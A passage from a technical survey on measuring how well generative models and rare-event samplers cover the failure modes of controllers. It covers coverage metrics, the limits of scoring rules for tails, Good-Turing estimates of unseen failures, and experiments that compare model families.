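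The two-corner problem doesn't satisfy the assumption over the whole plane, but it does within each quadrant if the tester measures extremeness outwards from the origin. The longer version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), allows for this. If the tester had tried no situations with negative x₀ and positive x₁, that whole quadrant would count as a possible failure, so the upper bound would be at least 0.25. The missing tests would make the bound too high to be useful, but they wouldn't make the system look safer than it is.

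Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 samples, its bounds always contained the true value. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one dominating point and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well with two Gaussians, but choosing two requires knowing or guessing the number of failure modes.

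In their other main test, a car follows a human driver whose acceleration changes at random every four seconds for a minute, so 15 numbers describe each situation. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 if it had used the boxes directly. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of random testing. Random testing found no crashes within the 10,000-run budget, so there was no reference value to check the bounds against.

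The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula for keeping a safe distance, rather than a learned controller. Arief and colleagues describe the scenario as only close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply even here. A neural network controller could satisfy the assumption even less well. It might handle a strong gust correctly but fail in a weaker one that its training didn't cover. A single safe run in the strong gust would then wrongly mark the weaker one as safe.

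## Measuring coverage against known failures

A tester who already has a set of failures from another source, usually random testing, can use it as a reference sample and check how much of it a generator reproduces. If the generator is meant to imitate ordinary operation instead of failures, the reference sample consists of recordings held out of training. The check can't detect that a generator misses a failure mode if the reference sample doesn't contain that mode.

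### Held-out likelihood

For a model with a density, the simplest measure is the average log-likelihood of the reference sample. A tester can compute it exactly for Gaussian mixtures, autoregressive models and flows, but can compute only a lower bound for VAEs and an approximation for diffusion and flow-matching models. For a GAN, the tester can only estimate it from samples.

As in training, rare events barely affect the average log-likelihood. If a model gives a failure mode that makes up 0.3% of all failures a hundredth of its true probability but gets everything else right, the expected log-likelihood falls by about 0.011 nats, which is hard to detect with 1,000 reference failures. If each failure is described by 1,200 independent standard Gaussian numbers, its log-density has a standard deviation of about 24 nats, so the average over 1,000 failures has a standard error of about 0.8 nats.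 Comparing two models on the same failures cancels some of this variation. Inspecting the reference failures with the lowest log-density also helps, because a mode that the model has dropped completely may score hundreds of nats below the rest.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, removed the outer part of the latent space of a VAE trained on handwritten digits, which made its samples less varied. The negative log-likelihood of reconstructed test images improved slightly, from 41.4 to 40.2, but the k-nearest-neighbour coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291.

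### What a score can reveal about a tail

Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to model F when the outcome is y. It is proper if, when outcomes come from a distribution G, no model has a lower expected penalty than G. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a model with the right tail from one with the wrong tail.

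Let G be the true distribution and let F have a heavier tail, so that extreme values are more probable under F by a factor that grows without limit. The proof mixes the two:

F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G.

However small λ is, nearly all of the mixture's probability far enough into the tail comes from F, so the mixture has the wrong tail. But as λ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches that of G. For example, the mixture's density is at least (1 − λ) times that of G everywhere, so with λ = 10⁻⁶ its expected log-likelihood is at most about 10⁻⁶ nats below G's. Brehmer and Strokorb's result holds for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, including rules that give extra weight to the tail.

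In this construction the model's tail is too heavy. A tail that is too light is worse for testing, and the likelihood penalty for it can be just as small. Suppose that one sensor error in a thousand exceeds a threshold u, and that the chance of an error beyond u also exceeding x is (u/x)². Suppose also that a model is correct up to u but has an exponential tail beyond it, with the same average excess over u. The model's expected log-likelihood is only 0.0002 nats lower than that of the true distribution, but it underestimates the probability of errors larger than 20u by a factor of about 450,000.

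Brehmer and Strokorb also ask whether one could score a tail property directly, as squared error scores an estimate of the mean. Squared error works because its expected value is lowest only at the true mean. Many tail properties can't have such a score, because a mixture takes the larger of its components' values:

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)) for any λ between 0 and 1.

The largest possible value is one such property, and the coefficient of tail dependence, which describes how readily two quantities become extreme together, is another. Suppose such a property T equals a under F₀ and a larger value b under F₁. A score that worked would give a the lower expected penalty when outcomes come from F₀, and b the lower one when they come from F₁. If outcomes come from a mixture that gives F₁ weight λ, the difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly with λ, so the penalties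 must be equal at some λ between 0 and 1. But T equals b for that mixture, so b should have the strictly lower penalty there, and therefore no such score exists.

These results concern the limit of ever more extreme values. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the gust exceeded once in 10,000 flights, behave better, and a tester can often use these instead. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can still take large samples, even when a suitable score exists. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem and argues that there is no benefit in using proper scoring rules to assess tail behaviour.

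### Precision and recall

Some measures need only samples, so they work for every family. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split the comparison in two. Precision describes how much of the generator's output belongs to the reference distribution P, and recall how much of P the generator's distribution Q reaches. Formally, Q has precision α at recall β if both distributions contain a common part μ:

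P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs, which form a curve. When there are finitely many kinds of situation ω, the curve consists of the points

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)), β(λ) = α(λ)/λ,

for every positive λ. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.

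Suppose that 50% of a controller's failures are falls to the left, 49.7% are falls to the right and 0.3% are falls backwards. A generator that never produces backward falls has a maximum recall of 0.997. If it produces them a hundred times too rarely, its maximum recall is 1, because it can still produce all three kinds of fall. Maximum precision and maximum recall can both be 1 for very different distributions, as long as the same situations are possible under each. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* for estimating the whole precision-recall curve.

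To estimate the curve for images, Sajjadi and colleagues convert each image to a list of features with a trained network, sort the reference and generated images together into 20 clusters, and compare how many of each fall into every cluster. They tested it on photographs from ten classes, with five classes in the reference sample. A generated set with four of the five classes and another with all five plus an extra one had similar values of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard single score for image generators. The curves distinguished the two sets, showing a loss of recall for the first and of precision for the second. But each of these classes made up a large share of the data. A failure mode that accounts for three samples in a thousand could easily share a cluster with a common one and not show up in the curve.

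*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) replaces the clusters with balls, one around each point, that reach to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Precision is the share of generated points that lie in at least one reference ball, and recall is the share of reference points that lie in at least one generated ball. These two values estimate only the end points of the precision-recall curve.

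### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues found that a single outlier can distort both measures, because its nearest neighbours are far away and its ball is huge. They use only the balls around reference points. With reference points x₁, …, x_N, generated points y₁, …, y_M and reference balls B₁, …, B_N, they define

density = (1/(kM)) · (number of pairs i, j with yⱼ in Bᵢ),

coverage = (1/N) · (number of balls Bᵢ that contain at least one yⱼ).

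A small example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose a constant sensor error makes a pendulum fall, to the left if the error is negative and to the right if it is positive. The reference failures have errors of −4, 4, 5 and 7. With k = 1, their balls are the intervals from −12 to 4, 3 to 5, 4 to 6 and 5 to 9. The first ball is wide because the only fall to the left has no neighbour on its own side.

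| Generated errors | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5.5, 5.8, 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3.9, 5.5, 5.8, 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| −20, 4.5, 5.8, 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The first generator produces only falls to the right, and both recall and coverage show that a quarter of the reference is missing. The second also produces only falls to the right, but its error of 3.9 lies just inside the wide ball around −4, so coverage is perfect. The third produces an error of −20, which may be far beyond anything the sensor could produce. The ball around this stray point is wide enough to contain −4, so recall is perfect even though the generator produces nothing near −4. Density exceeds 1 in all three rows, so it isn't a proportion.

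If the generator matches the reference distribution exactly, the expected coverage is

1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)],

which approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large, equal samples. The reason is that a ball stays empty only if the k points nearest its centre, out of both sets, all come from the reference sample. With 1,000 points in each set and k = 5, which Delecki and colleagues used to evaluate Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, a perfect sampler would score 0.969 on average. Their F-16 result of 0.981 is higher. This doesn't make the model better than perfect, since a generator that simply replays the reference sample would score 1.

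### Features, neighbours and dimension

All the ball-based measures depend on a choice of distance. For images, researchers usually compare features computed by a network trained on photographs, but these features can work poorly on other data. When Naeem and colleagues tested a generator of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with features from such a network and 0.653 with features from a network with random weights, for the same samples and reference data.

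Controller testers have to choose whether to compare the disturbances or the resulting trajectories. Delecki and colleagues describe comparing trajectories. Ordinary step-by-step distance can also mislead on time series, because a brief gust at step 50 is as far from the same gust at step 52 as from one at step 150. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) computes density and coverage with dynamic time warping, which stretches two series to align them before comparing them. Whether this method suits a controller depends on whether the timing of the gust matters.

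The results also depend on the number of neighbours, k. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a larger k raises both precision and recall, and chose k = 3 with 50,000 images in each set. Sykes and colleagues prove that the expected value of their nearest-neighbour estimate approaches the true curve if k grows with the sample size N, but more slowly than N. They suggest making k proportional to √N, which is about 32 for 1,000 points. With k = 32, a mode with fewer than 33 reference points would have balls that reach into other modes, so rare modes would be harder to see.

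In high dimensions, ordinary variation across all the coordinates can hide a large difference in a few of them. Two independent standard Gaussian vectors with 1,200 coordinates are about 49 apart, give or take 1. If they also differ by 10 in one coordinate, a huge error for a single sensor reading, the distance grows to about 50, which is within the usual variation.

The balls also become too large. Each of these vectors is about 34.6 from the centre, but the ball around it has a radius of about 47 when there are 1,000 vectors and k = 5. Every ball therefore contains the centre, and a generator that produced only the average situation would have a coverage of 1. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a similar effect. Coverage stayed at 1 as the spread parameter of the generated points rose from 0.2 to 1, then dropped to 0 above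 1. Real trajectories usually vary in far fewer directions than independent noise, so the effect should be weaker for them. Adaptive stress testing had near-zero coverage on the lunar lander, which shows that the metric can still detect a collapsed sampler there.

### Thirty checks and a repair

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics, each with one for realism and one for diversity, on artificial data for which they knew how a good metric should behave. The six diversity metrics each passed between 9 and 13 of the 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Naeem and colleagues' coverage passed 13, as did one other metric, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' recall passed 9.

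Coverage passed the two checks closest to a tester's problem, in which the generator lost nine of the reference's ten modes, either one at a time or all nine gradually at the same time. Recall did not detect the gradual loss. Coverage failed a related check in which the generator first lacked some modes and later produced new ones. None of the six diversity metrics behaved correctly when one broad generated mode covered two real ones, or when the distributions differed in only one of many dimensions.

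The metrics were also sensitive to sample size. When Räisä and colleagues tested them on two cubes that overlapped in a fifth of their volume, all of them changed with the size of the dataset, many even at around 10,000 points. The values should have been close to 0.2, but none was. High-dimensional geometry may explain these errors. In 64 dimensions, two unit cubes shifted by only 0.025 along every axis overlap in a fifth of their volume, so points from one lie very close to points from the other.

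Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They think generators can still be compared, with care, and recommend checking whether several metrics agree. A coverage of 0.88 therefore doesn't establish that a sampler reaches 88% of failures, but a gap between 0.88 and 0.03 on the same reference sample is informative.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, propose a repair. Their Clipped Coverage counts how many generated points lie in each reference ball, instead of checking only whether there is one:

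(1/N) · Σ min(nᵢ/k, 1),

where nᵢ is the number of generated points in Bᵢ. They then calculate what this average would be if a share x of the generated points were useless and the rest perfect, and rescale it so that the score is 1 − x. When they replaced generated photographs with noise step by step, theirs was the only coverage metric that fell in proportion. By this measure, the best generators of one set of small photographs scored about 0.4, equivalent to a sample in which 60% of the images are useless.

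Salvy and colleagues report that their metrics also perform well on Räisä and colleagues' checks. They acknowledge that they haven't analysed how the scores behave as sample size grows without limit, and that the scores don't detect a generator that has memorised its training data. *GICDM* (2026) corrects for hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. On a modified version of the same checks, this correction improved Clipped Coverage's results in tests of whether scores reach their expected values, such as 1 for perfect data.

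### A rare mode among 1,000 reference failures

Even a perfect metric of this kind would give a rare mode little weight. A mode with 0.3% of failures contributes about three of 1,000 reference points, so losing it can lower coverage by at most 0.003. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.005 between Delecki and colleagues' five F-16 runs. On the lander the standard deviation was 0.043, so even losing a mode with 4% of all failures could look like ordinary variation between runs. These standard deviations also exclude the variation from drawing a new reference sample.

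The expected loss is much smaller than 0.003. With k = 5, the ball around each of the three points extends to that point's fifth-nearest neighbour. Only two of the five neighbours belong to the same mode, so the ball reaches into another mode, like the ball around −4 in the pendulum example. If the generator drops the mode but samples the others correctly, the ball is empty with probability about 1/8, compared with 1/32 for a perfect sampler. Dropping the mode therefore lowers the expected coverage by about 0.0003.

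Clipped Coverage would do somewhat better, because a ball that reaches into another mode contains about three generated points on average instead of five. But each reference point counts for a thousandth of the score before rescaling, so three missed points would still be hard to notice.

If a mode accounts for 0.1% of failures, a reference sample of 1,000 failures has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it entirely. For a mode that accounts for 0.3%, the chance is about 5%. When k = 5, the sample needs at least six failures from a mode to keep the balls inside it. For a 95% chance of including at least six from the 0.1% mode, the sample needs about 10,500 failures.

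### The price of a reference sample

Delecki and colleagues collected their reference failures by random sampling. The table gives the computing time in days on a single processor core. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Delecki and colleagues | Failure probability | Random runs | Core-days | Core-days per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 3.5 | 0.8 |
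| Intersection | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Lunar lander | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 520 | 460 |

The lander simulation takes about 0.02 seconds per run, but collecting 10,500 failures would still require about 19 billion runs, or 13 years on one core. If the lander failed once in a billion landings, even 1,000 failures would take about 700 years. A cluster can divide this time among many cores, but that would not be enough for a simulator that needs a minute per run.

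A tester who can collect such a sample hardly needs the generator. A thousand failures from random sampling are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 3%, and they come from the true failure distribution. Coverage is therefore most useful for comparing methods on test problems where failures are fairly common. Applying the result to a controller that fails far less often assumes that the method misses no more failure modes when failures are rarer.

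### Making rare modes count

One remedy is to score each failure mode separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this with classes of photographs and found that, for classes such as "Lemon" and "Broccoli", an image generator had a good FID but very low recall, so it was missing much of the variety within them. If a controller's failure modes were scored this way, a lost mode would get a score of zero instead of changing an average by 0.003.

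With only three reference failures in a mode, counting the generated failures that belong to it is more reliable than drawing balls around the reference ones. Three out of 1,000 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Even at the lower figure, 5,000 failures from a correct sampler would have only about a 5% chance of containing none from that mode. About two thirds of the diffusion model's lander samples fail, so producing 5,000 failures takes roughly 7,500 simulations, far fewer than the two billion used to produce the reference sample. The tester must still recognise the mode from three examples, which a clustering algorithm might treat as outliers of a larger group.

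Tail-weighted scores suit rare events that are extreme in a single quantity. One example is the weighted continuous ranked probability score,

∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where F(x) is the model's probability of a value up to x, y is the recorded value, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Setting w(x) to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it removes the influence of the model's errors on ordinary values. A flow with too light a tail for gusts might then score visibly worse than one with the right tail. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem still applies beyond any range the data can reach, and if the threshold is the 99.9th percentile, only one recording in a thousand lies above it. The score also can't detect a missing combination of individually ordinary conditions.

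The third remedy is to plant failures whose probability is known in advance. In the two-corner problem, a tester can draw reference failures by sampling each coordinate from the part of the Gaussian beyond 3 and choosing the corner at random. Drawing a thousand takes a fraction of a second, however far out the corners lie. The same approach works with a simulated controller if the tester adds a defect triggered by a chosen combination of conditions, such as late braking when glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian occur together. A tester who knows the operating distribution can calculate the probability of that combination and change the conditions to make the defect as rare as required.

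Planted failures can show how rare a mode must be before a generator begins to lose it, which a random sample of practical size could not. But the tester chooses where to plant them, so a generator that finds a planted defect with a simple trigger may still miss the irregular, scattered failures of a neural network.

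## Estimating the failures not yet found

Measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, but testers of a reliable controller usually have only the failures they have found so far and need to estimate what is missing. One method, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is to count the kinds of failure that have turned up exactly once.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a tester draws 500 failures of a driving controller from a fixed source, such as random simulation or a trained generator, and sorts them by cause:

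| Kind of failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Late braking for a stopped car | 310 |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | 142 |
| Another car cutting in | 31 |
| Missing lane markings | 9 |
| Two further kinds | 2 each |
| Four further kinds | 1 each |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as f₁/n, where n is the number of failures drawn so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons. Here the estimate is 4/500, or 0.8%, so the tester can expect a new kind about once in 125 further failures.

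To see why this works, set aside any one of the 500 failures. It belongs to a kind that the other 499 lack only if it is a singleton, which is true of four failures in 500. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the average value of f₁/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the average total probability of the kinds that n − 1 draws miss. Statisticians call this total the missing mass. For n draws the estimate is slightly too high, here by about 0.002 percentage points. Estimators with less bias, such as the one in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), would therefore hardly change the result.

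Chance variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, or a typical error of 3.5 percentage points for 500 draws. That worst case arises when a large share of the draws are singletons. In the example, the standard error is approximately √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that have appeared twice. It comes to 0.6 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be close to zero or nearly 2%.

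If there were no singletons, the estimate would be zero, but the list could still be incomplete. A kind of failure that makes up 0.1% of the total has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 draws.

The missing mass is a share of failures. If the 500 failures came from random simulation and the controller fails once in 100,000 runs, a missing mass of 0.8% corresponds to one failure of an unseen kind in 12.5 million runs. The estimate doesn't show whether the 0.8% consists of four kinds with 0.2% each or 80 kinds with 0.01% each.

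### Residual risk in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which looks for bugs in a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Here, a kind is a path that an input takes through the program's code. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 singletons, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 singletons, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

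No input had crashed the program. Böhme argues that any crashing inputs must then belong to kinds that haven't appeared yet, so the same figure is an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a crash. This bound can be too low for a learned controller, which can fail in a type of traffic that it has handled safely many times. If a tester sorts 10,000 safe runs into a few common types of traffic, there may be no singletons, and the bound will then be zero. By the 3/n rule for random testing, the controller could still fail in up to 0.03% of runs.

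Böhme also estimates how many kinds are missing, using a formula from ecology:

unseen kinds ≈ ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂).

For the driving controller, this gives about four. For libjpeg-turbo after 24 hours, when 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice, it gives 107 undiscovered paths, which would mean AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could reach. But by the end of the week AFL had found roughly 300 more, so the true share after 24 hours was below 95%.

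One possible reason is that the Good-Turing estimate assumes a fixed source, while AFL changes as it runs, concentrating on inputs similar to those that led to new paths. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers of this type, so an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, the cross-entropy method and OGAN also change as they find failures. A tester should therefore stop training the generator, draw a new batch from it, and calculate the estimate from that batch alone.

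A single run can also show several kinds of failure. A car might leave its lane, brake too late and hit a barrier, and if all three were new, the run would add three singletons. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth run takes an unusual route and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs then gives an impossible probability of 10.2 for something new. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this estimate's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's.

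### Deciding when a traffic log is complete

Developers of self-driving cars similarly need to know whether their recordings cover every type of traffic situation. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a rule for when to stop collecting. They sort the recorded traffic into types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and add an imaginary type with a small probability p_new. Simulations then draw types at random until every type has appeared (the coupon collector's problem). If the number of recordings exceeds the number of draws needed in 95% of the simulations, and no new type has turned up, they conclude with 95% confidence that no unseen type has a probability of p_new or more.

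Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied this rule to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They sorted the recordings into categories using a VAE variant that represents each recording by the nearest entry in a fixed list, with one category per entry. The table gives the number of recordings needed for 95% confidence.

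| Study and number of categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues: 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues: 30, many of them rare | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues: 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues: 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues: 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

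When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the number of recordings needed is 3/p_new, the same as for random testing. (The figure of 332,544 is about 11% higher than this calculation allows.) More recordings are needed when some known types are as rare as the imaginary one or rarer. But the developer has already recorded those types, and waiting for them to reappear provides no evidence about unseen ones. In every row, 3/p_new recordings are therefore enough to answer Hauer and colleagues' question.

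Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, which contradicts the earlier study. The size of the smallest categories can explain their results. They sorted 9,841 recordings, so a category with one recording (a singleton) has a probability of about 0.0001, and it takes about 29,500 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it. For the same chance of drawing both of two singletons, it takes about 36,000. These numbers are close to the results for 128 and 253 categories in the first column, which suggests that the finer sortings produced one and two singletons, respectively. The corresponding Good-Turing estimates would be 0.01% and 0.02%.

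Neither study establishes that a real log is complete. Hauer and colleagues made up three of their four distributions and based the fourth on published driving data. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their recordings to include about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and straight driving, so the category frequencies do not match those of motorway traffic. Their method also assigns every recording to the nearest existing category, so the check would not detect a completely new situation.

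Sorting by hand has a similar weakness. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish between covering everything relevant in the driving data and everything relevant in the conditions a car is designed for. A database could fully cover the driving data and still contain no snow if nobody had recorded any. Their metrics use predefined tags to describe each scenario, and Roßberg and colleagues object that such tags can't reveal a type of situation nobody thought to define.

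### How the sorting changes the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the tester categorizes failures. It is zero if all 500 driving failures go into one category and 100% if each failure gets its own. If splitting the ten original categories by weather raises the number of categories containing only one failure from 4 to 12, the estimate triples from 0.8% to 2.4%, although the failures are the same.

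All of these figures can be correct because they estimate different things. A new combination of cause and weather is more likely than a new cause. A useful convention for engineers is to treat two failures as the same kind if one repair would fix both. The tester should define the kinds before counting, since moving two of the four singletons into existing kinds would halve the estimate. Automatic clustering has the same problem, because its settings determine whether an unusual failure forms its own cluster or joins a larger one.

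### Looking for near-duplicates

The birthday test needs no categories, only a way to recognise near-duplicates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised it to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. It takes its name from the fact that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. A batch of s samples contains about s²/2 pairs. If the generator produces N distinct outputs with equal probability, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so

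probability of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/(2N)).

This reaches 50% when N is about 0.72s². Arora and Zhang round this to s². Their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of s images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Inspect these pairs by eye for duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

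They tested several early GANs on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a standard design at the time, were enough to contain duplicates, which suggests that it could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training data. ALI, which trains an encoder along with the generator, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces were not copies of training images. In DCGAN, the number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory of limited discriminators had suggested it might.

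The results also varied between classes. A GAN trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object produced duplicate cars and frogs in batches of 50, but duplicate ships only in batches of 500. The s² rule therefore gives estimates of about 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct ships, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

This method could not compare VAEs with GANs because the VAEs' faces were too blurry for anyone to decide whether two were the same. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) later replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimated that its GAN could produce about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of its training set. All these results concern models from 2018 or earlier, so they are not evidence about current generators.

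A generator with many different outputs can still produce duplicates. Arora and Zhang point out that if one image has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 will probably contain it at least twice, however varied the rest are. Traffic is similarly uneven, since much of it is cars following each other at a steady speed. The tester also has to decide how close two trajectories must be to count as duplicates. If trajectories vary in ten independent directions, halving that distance makes the estimated number of distinct trajectories about a thousand times larger.

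Even an accurate count of the distinct scenes a generator can produce would not show which events are missing. A generator could produce a million distinct scenes on dry roads and none on wet ones. That generator would pass the birthday test more easily than one that produced a thousand scenes covering every failure mode.

### Why samples can't reveal what a model omits

Suppose a generator never produces glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian together, and two controllers behave identically except that one fails in this combination. Both controllers get the same result on every test drawn from the generator, so no statistic calculated from those tests can distinguish them. In practice, the same is true if the generator produces the combination too rarely for it to appear in the tests.

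The Good-Turing estimate can therefore be accurate and still misleading. If a GAN trained on a pendulum's failures produces only falls to the left, 1,000 samples will contain one kind of failure and no singletons. The estimate correctly indicates that more samples from this GAN are unlikely to show anything new, but the samples omit falls to the right, which make up half of the real failures.

Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose estimates hold only for the inputs they can generate, and compares a fuzzer to a net that misses species smaller than its mesh. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) also note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. The estimate can also be too high. *NOVA* (2026) points out that a generator's unseen output includes invalid cases, so the Good-Turing estimate is only an upper bound on the probability of a new valid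 case. A generator that keeps producing impossible traffic will have many singletons and so appear to have much left to discover.

Importance weights help only partly. If the tester draws n situations from a proposal q(x) and sorts the failures among them, the sum

(1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x) over the singletons

estimates the probability, under the operating distribution p(x), of a failure of an unseen kind. This corrects for kinds that the proposal produces too often or too rarely, but not for kinds that it never produces.

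### Evidence from other sources

To find the failures that one generative model omits, a tester needs situations from another source. The easiest source is a second generative model. If a diffusion model produces a failure mode that is absent from a large batch of GAN samples, the GAN either omits that mode or produces it very rarely.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish are in both. If a flow finds 12 kinds of failure and a diffusion model finds 10, with 8 in common, the same method estimates a total of 12 × 10/8 = 15 kinds. The two models have together found 14, so only one seems to be missing. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause,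 and the two samples are not independent. Both objections apply to generative models. Models trained on the same recordings are likely to miss the same failures, and if ten further kinds of failure involve conditions absent from those recordings, the estimate will still be 15.

Incident records don't depend on any model. A tester can take incidents not used in training and check whether the generator produces something similar to each. If it does so for all of 60 independent incidents, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such incidents. But the records mostly contain events serious enough to report, and many involve human drivers or earlier controllers. A new controller may fail in situations that never caused trouble before.

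Fresh field data come closest to the operating distribution. Suppose a developer records 10,000 new situations after training the generator, and 20 of them belong to kinds that don't appear in a large batch of its samples. Then about 0.2% of operation consists of situations that the generator omits or very rarely produces. The controller doesn't have to fail in any of them, or even be driving, so ordinary cars with the right sensors could collect the data. The developer can then recreate each new situation in simulation to see whether the controller handles it.

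As with random testing, rarer situations take more recordings to find, and consecutive scenes from one journey don't count as independent. The new recordings must also come from everywhere the controller will operate. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal situations common in the mountains.

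## Experiments that compare the families directly

In theory, a GAN incurs a smaller penalty for omitting a rare situation than a model trained by likelihood, although the penalty is tiny for both. An experiment could check this by changing only the training objective and counting the rare events in each model's samples. Most of the comparisons below change several things at once and evaluate typical samples instead of rare ones.

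### The same network under different objectives

The cleanest comparison is to train the same network in several ways. *Flow-GAN* (2017) trained a normalizing flow both by likelihood and adversarially, against a discriminator. A flow has an exact density however it is trained, so experimenters can compare held-out likelihoods directly.

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, studied networks that have no exact density. They trained each of two decoders, one with 10 latent numbers and one with 50, as a VAE, a GAN and a generative moment matching network, which learns to match many statistics of the data without a discriminator. All six models generated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

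Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a fixed variance to each model's output so that every model would have a density. An image then has a high density if the decoder can produce something close to it. The fixed variance limits the VAEs' scores. A VAE with a more flexible noise model reached at least 2,200 nats, more than twice the best test score in the comparison.

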